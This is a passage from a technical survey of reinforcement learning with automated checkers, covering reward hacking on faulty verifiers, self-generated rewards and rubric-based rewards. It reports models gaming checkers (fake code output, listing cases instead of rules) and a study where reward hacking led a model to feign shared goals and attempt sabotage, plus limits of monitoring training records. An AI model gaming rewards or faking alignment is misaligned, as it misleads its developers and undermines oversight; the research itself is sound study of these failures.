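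The "python" fault caused a collapse because of what came with the word. The model began writing imitation code followed by an invented result, and the checker rewarded it. Egashira and colleagues measure this kind of association with a trigger's conditional advantage. To calculate it, they take every response that contains the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average, and a negative value means that they are worse. The researchers trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

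| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase that tended to accompany bad answers ruined training. A rarer phrase with almost the same conditional advantage did little harm, because the model learned to answer correctly without using the phrase. Phrases that tended to accompany good answers caused training to plateau, whether common or rare.

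The checker's starting error rate predicts none of these results well. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse. The reliability of the trigger also matters, since the model stopped exploiting "python" when it earned a false reward only half the time. A plausible explanation is that correct answers, which always passed, soon earned more reward.

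Consistent false negatives were much less harmful. In one extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at the start included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, with a delay. It could recover because correct answers in Chinese still earned the reward. If a checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, the model can learn nothing about that subject.

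The same faults behave differently in different models. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that fault didn't affect it.

These were planted errors on easy sums, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary checkers in their review. In one case, a language model served as the judge and 94% of the policy's outputs became the same empty phrase. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy settled on blank responses.

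### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Programming tests let errors through in a different way. A test set that misses a bug will accept the same buggy program every time, but the missed bug usually differs from task to task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, meaning the main predictions and methods were fixed before the results existed.

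Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one copy using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds and scored both copies on new tasks using the stricter kind of test.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to ability. After 400 steps, the model trained on leaky tests and the model trained on stricter tests had both improved, and the latter was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75.

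However, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the stricter tests, so the update reinforced only those programs.

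Yet the policy didn't learn to produce more of these programs. They made up about the same share of rewarded responses at the end of training as at the beginning, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the test on one of them was too weak to detect a moderate increase. The evidence suggests that training with leaky tests left existing bugs in place but didn't introduce new ones, at least in small models writing short programs.

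### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that training taught a model to exploit a checker error. Their puzzles describe a set of trains and mark some as eastbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the marks, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the response labels every train correctly, so a response that just lists the eastbound trains also passes.

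The researchers built a second checker that renames the trains before testing the response. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. A response that passes only the first check has therefore used the shortcut of listing names.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 used the shortcut four times, and the smaller GPT-5 nano used it 368 times. Models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never used it. The shortcut was most common on hard puzzles, and GPT-5 mini used it more when given more computing time to reason. The comparison can't establish the cause, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models and the models differ in many other ways.

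Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and changed only the checker used as the reward. When they trained with the weak checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The weak checker's score then kept rising while the strict checker's stalled, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When they trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

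### Does training inherit reward hacking or amplify it?

Zhang's results support the view that a model learns the mistakes its checker accepts during pretraining, while those of Helff and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that both can be right, depending on how many prompts there are for which the checker accepts the same mistake.

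In theory, training doesn't change how common an accepted wrong answer is relative to the correct one, because the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. Suppose the checker accepts the correct answer, which a model gives 20% of the time, and one wrong answer, which it gives 5% of the time. If the model ended up producing only accepted responses, 80% would be correct and 20% wrong. The wrong answer would be four times as common as before, but its share of the accepted responses would be the same.

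Real training departs from this ideal because every prompt updates the same parameters. Suppose a checker for multiplication problems wrongly accepts the answer 11 on some of them. Accepting 11 on one problem makes the model more likely to give that answer on others, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. The rejections outweigh the acceptances if the checker accepts 11 on only a few problems, but if it accepts 11 on nearly all of them, there are too few rejections to correct the model.

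Li and colleagues tested the effect of a faulty checker using 64 multiplication problems and a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Before training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the accepted responses. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16.0%, though results varied widely between runs. With GRPO on sampled responses, the share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the difference between the two cases.

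Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers show that a wrong answer shared across prompts gains on the correct one when the fraction of its probability on prompts where the checker accepts it is higher than the model's overall pass rate. This fraction is weighted by how strongly the prompts affect one another. Because the pass rate rises during training, the same mistake can spread early and shrink later.

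This could explain the earlier results. A bug that passes one task's tests is useless on other tasks, while listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle. But Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. They planted the errors in a tiny model, and the direction of the change sometimes depended on the learning rate. Zhang also found that accepted bugs stayed steady, whereas Li and colleagues' experiment suggests they should decline.

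When repairing a checker, removing errors shared across problems can therefore help the model more than removing errors specific to each problem. In another experiment, the checker accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer left the model 98.7% accurate, compared with 90.9% after removing all the specific ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, so an error count would not distinguish between them.

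### When reward hacking spreads beyond the task

Reward hacking can also lead a model to misbehave outside the tasks it cheats on. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. In other settings, it began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims, sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals, and attempted sabotage.

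Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came partly from the model learning to do something it had been given reason to treat as wrong.

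If so, some checker errors may be less dangerous than others. Zhang points out that the buggy programs in the leaky-test experiment looked like honest attempts rather than deliberate cheating, though that experiment didn't test for wider effects.

### What training records can't reveal

If the checker is the only source of information about correctness, a developer can't in general catch the errors it accepts, even by monitoring the training run closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

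The argument compares a case where every response the checker accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The prompts, policy and checker are the same in both, so the checker gives the same verdicts and training makes the same updates. The complete record, including every response, reward and gradient, therefore has the same distribution in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often whether or not the checker has accepted wrong responses.

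The same reasoning rules out a guaranteed fix. If the checker accepts two different responses and one is wrong, the record doesn't show which. An adjustment that discourages the first response helps if that response is wrong, but it discourages the correct response if the second is the wrong one.

Monitoring can still help despite the proof, because a person, a second model or a stricter test can catch mistakes using information that isn't in the checker's verdicts. Moya and colleagues call a correctness label from such a source an audit. Their method uses audits to find a change in the parameters that makes the known accepted errors less likely, then removes any part of that change that would alter how fast overall acceptance is growing. In their model, every accepted response is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability the errors lose goes to correct responses.

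The test of the method used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on a mixture of correct and wrong responses. The model had to replace digits according to a rule, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were.

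The labels in this experiment came from known answers. Human auditors would be slower and would make mistakes, and a quarter of all accepted responses is still far too many to read in a large training run. Egashira and colleagues tried a cruder approach, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

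### Testing a checker before training

It is cheaper to find a fault before the policy does. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies fuzzing, a standard software technique in which a program generates many awkward inputs to see what breaks. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software), then tested them on wrong responses. Adding checks one at a time showed which repairs mattered most:

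| Task | Wrong responses accepted at first | Most useful repairs | Accepted after all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Requiring a marked final answer cut it to 23% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | Checking the values in the command cut it from 75% to 37% | 0% |
| Code | 55% | Checking the returned value cut it to 26%, and hidden tests to zero | 0% |

The zeros apply only to the responses that Ray generated, and the repairs were designed for the faults being tested. Ray also didn't train a language model, but used a simple simulation that repeatedly favoured high-scoring responses. In that simulation, the faulty mathematics checker gave an average reward of 0.97, although only about 16% of the responses were right.

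A stricter checker can accept fewer wrong responses but fail to read more of the responses it is given. On a set of mathematics responses, the widely used checker math-verify accepted 10 of the 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but it could read only 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third program, for tool calls, also accepted no wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A test of a checker should therefore include plenty of correct responses in different formats.

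Generated test cases may not resemble what the policy will write. Zhang avoided this by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running those that passed the original tests through the stricter ones. The results predicted which tasks would reward bad programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on tasks that appeared clean. The errors were concentrated enough that repairing the 18 worst test sets would have removed about half of them.

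Testing the checker on the starting model's responses can miss mistakes that appear only after the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the checker's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. A checker that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers may also make little difference in training. One far more accurate than math-verify improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

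### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Reward models trained on human preferences have a better-known version of the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model to stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the large model's score under reinforcement learning followed this curve:

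$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and further training makes the responses worse. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem.

A reward model's mistakes depend consistently on the text, so they resemble the "python" fault more than random noise. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates long answers does so on every prompt, and Li and colleagues found this kind of shared error most likely to grow. A reward model also returns a graded score, so the policy can usually find a response that scores a little higher. A pass/fail checker stops providing a signal once everything passes, so some of its faults lead to a plateau instead of a decline.

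Checkers are easier to repair than reward models. A developer can fix a faulty line of code and rerun the checker on all the old responses, whereas correcting a reward model usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining it. But it can still be hard to know when to stop training. In the train puzzles, there was no sign of trouble with the weak checker for the first 250 steps, and the problem never showed up in the checker's own score.

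## Can a model learn from prompts with no answers and no checker?

Every checker described so far relies on something outside the model, such as an answer key, test cases or a judge. Without these, the reward has to come from the policy's own responses or the probabilities it assigned while generating them. Such self-generated rewards can raise test scores quickly, but they can also reinforce mistakes, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes a right answer from a popular or confident wrong one.

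### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement as the reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The policy answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Each response then earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\big]$$

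Here $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, and $\mathrm{maj}$ picks the most common answer among the $N$ responses. The rest is ordinary GRPO, with the majority answer replacing the reference answer. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits problems with numerical answers better than essay writing.

Other methods reward confidence, which is high when the policy gives one next token nearly all the probability. A reward called self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from $U$, the distribution that treats all tokens as equally likely:

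$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The sum runs over the $|y|$ tokens of the response. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, a 50/50 split would score 0 and a 99/1 split would score 1.61. Related methods reward low entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the next token is certain.

All of these methods assume that a model is more often right when its answers agree with each other or when it is confident. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this for voting by sampling 64 responses to each prompt. Very common answers were generally right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers with a moderate share of the votes could easily be either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026)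 says that these methods are harder to design because there is still no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of a test, without the answers, and then scored it on the same questions. They drew 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average across four tests. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 26.8% to 35.0% on average. Models trained on one test also did better on the others, so they hadn't only memorised answers.

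After training, a typical single response from the Qwen model was right more often than the original model's majority vote. As the model improved, so did its majority votes, which gave later updates better labels. On the MATH-500 test, the model improved almost as fast as when the researchers trained it on the true answers to the same questions.

A smaller Qwen model improved less on harder questions, gaining 45 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest.

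The AIME result is puzzling because the initial vote was right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, which they call a "lucky hit". When wrong answers are widely scattered, most of them differ from the voted answer even if it is also wrong, so they correctly earn 0.

But this percentage overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose eight responses to 2x + 3 = 7 give the answer 5 twice, the correct answer 2 once, and five other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 5. Five of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO gives the two responses ending in 5 an advantage of +1.73 and all the others, including the correct one, −0.58, so the update favours a wrong answer. The improvement probably comes instead from questions on which the vote was right, and from learning on one question that helped on another.

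### Why the first majority answer takes over

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. With voting, the rewarded responses are those that give the majority answer. At $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that starts at 40% therefore moves to about 83%. Here is what happens on 2x + 3 = 7 if that answer is wrong and each round starts from the policy that the previous one produced:

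| Final answer | At the start | After one ideal round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (wrong, most common) | 40% | 83.1% | 97.3% |
| 2 (correct) | 30% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| All others | 30% | 8.4% | 1.3% |

If 2 had been the most common answer, it would have risen to 83% instead. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

In March 2026, He and colleagues turned this into a theorem about repeated updates on a prompt. Its two assumptions are that the same answer wins the vote in every round, which is plausible when $N$ is large, and that every update makes that answer more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority answer's probability approaches 100%, and the remaining probability is multiplied by about $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. In the limit, the policy gives only the answer that won the first vote, but it keeps the different ways of reaching that answer in their original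 proportions.

This rate describes ideal rounds. A real update covers only part of the distance, so convergence takes longer. Strictly, the second assumption must also require the increases to stay large enough, since a probability can rise forever and still level off below 100%. He et al. extend the analysis to confidence rewards and conclude that those sharpen the model's initial preferences too.

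### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers. At first, the model trained on votes matched or beat the other on three competition tests. Its scores then fell while its reward kept rising.

The researchers tried to prevent this for five self-generated rewards by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per prompt. Some settings delayed the decline, but almost none avoided it. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

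Wrong labels seem to be the main cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in three Qwen3 models. Removing the prompts on which the vote was wrong stabilised performance. With those prompts included, the votes became less accurate before the scores dropped, so each round of training produced worse labels for the next.

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

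Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers trained separately on each of six problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The model then began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. These were favourable test cases, however, because single-problem training had already corrected both.

With 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more it began to exploit the reward. In repeated runs, training always collapsed with 512 problems and never with 32. Scores on other tests rose even when the researchers chose 32 problems whose initial votes were almost all wrong. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. This would also explain TTRL's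 success on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

The time a model takes to collapse may help developers choose a starting model. In a comparison of seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. Testing for collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. He and colleagues say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and checking that requires true answers.

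### Short answers and repeated phrases

The form of collapse depends on the reward. In He and colleagues' comparison, models trained with majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. The voting reward depends only on the final answer, so changing the wording alone does not increase the policy's reward.

One method rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing shorter responses, and its answers became too short to be useful.

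Averaging entropy over tokens removes the penalty for length but rewards padding with predictable text. Suppose a response has 20 tokens with an average entropy of 1.0. Adding 180 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with an entropy of 0.01, cuts the average to 0.11. The policy looks far more confident although its reasoning hasn't changed. Both entropy-based rewards in the comparison led to this kind of repetition, as did the direct reward for likelihood that Yoon and colleagues tried on instructions with constraints.

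### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the work of Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They tried several rewards on the model, some of them deliberately useless. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
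| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked nearly as well here as rewarding true answers, but it beat random rewards by less than six points. Most of its gain therefore didn't depend on the votes being informative.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before the training, 65% of its responses contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

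Other models do worse when they write code. A version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. Useless rewards mostly failed to improve the OLMo and Llama models in the study.

It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen any habit, since their advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which lets the probabilities of common tokens rise more than those of rare ones. When they removed the clipping, performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they name the clipping bias as the cause and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability.

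*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this account and argues that the model had seen the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the prompt format probably made the starting score too low, in which case some of the apparent improvement came from adapting to the format.

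Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They suggest that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded at random.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that suggestion on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully selected data. Both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so neither had fewer wrong responses to reinforce. The later version still improved more. When the responses came from the later version, it gained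 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier version, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. One run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but a gain that large was unusual.

The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Training an OLMo model on these prompts with random rewards raised its score on real problems from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23%. These results suggest that training can bring out skills a model already has even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, though researchers haven't settled how.

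Reported gains from self-generated rewards need to be compared with gains from random rewards, on several model families and on questions newer than the models. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, it worked well on the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on Llama and Mistral models, so the results also depend on the details of training.

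### Reweighting the votes with SpeCal

In *SpeCal* (November 2026), Tang, Zhu and colleagues try to get more from the same votes by using the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. They average these over each response to get one vector, then compare the eight vectors in a group.

It first gives the group a weight:

$$w_G = m_G \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\eta_G - 0.45)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

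Here $m_G$ measures how much the responses differ overall, and $\eta_G$ is the share of the available directions in which they differ. Eight vectors can vary around their average in at most seven directions. If the variation is spread evenly over three of them, $\eta_G$ is 0.43 and the exponential factor is almost 1. The factor falls to 0.47 if it is all in one direction, and to 0.09 if it is spread evenly over all seven. The idea is that a useful group contains a few distinct approaches, rather than copies of one response or eight unrelated attempts.

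The method then gives more weight to responses that differ from the rest of the group along directions in which the other responses also differ from one another. It multiplies the usual advantages by these weights and leaves the reward unchanged.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two models. These are average scores on six mathematics tests, over three runs:

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
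|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 37.7 |
| Low token entropy | 37.2 | 22.4 |
| Self-certainty | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| SpeCal | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| True answers | 46.7 | 51.1 |

The entropy reward, which helped the Qwen model, badly damaged the Llama-based one. SpeCal scored within about a point of training on true answers, but it adds no outside information. All its weights are positive, so if a wrong answer wins the vote, the responses that gave it still have positive advantages, and SpeCal can weaken the resulting update but not reverse it.

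### Self-made tasks checked by running code

Running code can supply the missing answers, even for tasks that the model invents. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, creates coding tasks and executes code to produce correct reference solutions. For example, a model might write a function that adds up the digits of a number and choose 472 as the input. Running the function gives 13. The question "What does this function return for 472?" then has a reliable answer, though no person wrote the question or solved it. Running the code doesn't show whether the question is worth practising, so the method still has to find tasks of suitable difficulty.

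Self-made tasks don't always have this kind of check. In *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model, the Coach, writes mathematics problems and another, the Player, tries to solve them. The Player's reward comes from majority voting over its responses. The method keeps only problems on which between 20% and 80% of the Player's responses agree with the majority. The Coach's reward for a problem is the Player's average reward on it multiplied by the change in the Player's accuracy on a fixed evaluation set.

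This improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by 4.9 points on average. The paper calls the method data-free, but preparing the Coach took 4,000 existing examples. True answers in the evaluation set also influence training through the Coach's reward.

Checks can improve voting on existing questions too. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers before choosing a label, so it can pick a less common answer over a popular wrong one.

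He et al. trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, using the model's own checks of its answers as the reward. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit errors in its own checks, and then recovered. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, so this result may not carry over to tasks where checking is hard.

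### Scoring by a second model

Voting can't handle essays or advice because no two responses share a final answer. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, score such responses with a second model, usually from a different family. The reward for each token is how likely the second model, $\pi_\phi$, finds it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

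The second model only reads the response and needs no further training. The researchers used a version of Google's Gemma to train six small models on ordinary requests. Two language models then judged the results, and all six beat their original versions. The smallest pretrained Qwen model won 71.4% of its comparisons.

Part of this gain didn't require a competent scorer. In separate runs with the same Qwen model, a scorer with random weights produced a win rate of 55.8%, where 50% would mean no change. Using the starting model as its own scorer gave 63.0%, and the best scorer from another model family gave 70.0%.

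Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches DPO without using preference data. But in direct comparisons, their model won only 44.0% of the time against one trained with DPO. The two were closer when each faced the same third model, winning 36.2% and 37.6% of the time. The method needs no new ratings, but the Gemma scorer had itself been trained to follow instructions, presumably with human help. The method also rewards responses that sound like the scorer's own, so it may pass on the scorer's mistakes.

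### Buying answers for selected prompts

A developer who can afford some true answers has to decide which prompts to spend them on. Wang and colleagues measure the value of an answer by how much it would change the update. They calculate the advantages from the majority label and from the true answer, then take the distance between the two lists:

$$s = \lVert A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert_2$$

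Suppose four of eight responses give the same answer and win the vote. If that answer is right, the distance is 0, because knowing the true answer would not change the update. If it is wrong and two of the other responses are right, the distance is 5.0. If all eight are wrong, the distance is 2.8, because knowing the true answer would cancel a harmful update, but there would be no correct response to reinforce.

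The distance is unknown until someone supplies the answer, so CARE predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the majority vote is right, using the model's hidden states, the lengths of the responses and the spread of their answers. Prompts with reliable votes keep their majority labels. A second classifier ranks the remaining prompts by expected distance, and CARE obtains answers for the highest-ranked ones and drops the rest. The new answers also serve as training data for the classifiers.

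In the experiments, published in May 2026, the "purchased" answers came from an existing dataset. CARE used them for 20% of the prompts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote on every prompt | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
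| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every prompt | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying answers for randomly chosen prompts worked no better than buying none, because wrong votes on the other prompts still drove the model towards collapse. Random selection did better when the researchers dropped those other prompts and trained only on the bought answers. CARE's advantage therefore comes partly from choosing which answers to buy and partly from leaving out prompts whose votes it rates as unreliable.

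## Can written criteria replace human ratings where no rule applies?

When a request has no single right answer, as with medical advice or a scientific explanation, a judge model can score responses against a rubric stored with the prompt. But the judge is a language model, so the wording of a response can change its score.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

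| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 5 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −2 |

The negative weight marks a fault. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ describes the response and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as:

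$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response that recommends cold water and butter, and never mentions a doctor, scores (5 + 0 + 0)/10 = 0.5. Without the butter it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A response that explains when to see a doctor and avoids butter, but forgets the cold water, scores (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Whoever sets the weights has decided that the first and third responses are equally good.

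*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, uses a different formula. It subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives 0.375 and 0.625 for the first two responses. GRPO would usually compute the same advantages from either formula, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. The exception is when a response has a negative total, which Autorubric raises to zero, so a response that only recommends butter scores the same as an empty one.

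### Constitutions and safety rules

Training on written criteria is older than RLVR. Anthropic wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests without being evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and revise its own harmful responses according to written principles, then trained a new model on the revisions. The new model produced pairs of responses, and a judge model chose the less harmful response in each pair according to one of 16 principles drawn at random.

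These choices gave 182,831 comparisons without any human ratings of harm. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. People had also written the principles and many of the harmful prompts. Too much training produced stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

OpenAI's version used much more specific criteria. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when details were left to raters, some favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. The researchers broke the desired behaviour into true-or-false statements, such as "Response contains a short apology". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of the probabilities became a safety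 reward.

The researchers added this reward to the score of a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. They also labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained with human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The human safety ratings had lowered the score by making the model too cautious. The grader's average accuracy rose from 44% with the smallest model to 94% with the largest.

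In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall the company's written safety policies and reason about them before answering. People wrote the policies, but not the reasoning or the answers. These three papers show where the idea came from, but either company may train its current models differently.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

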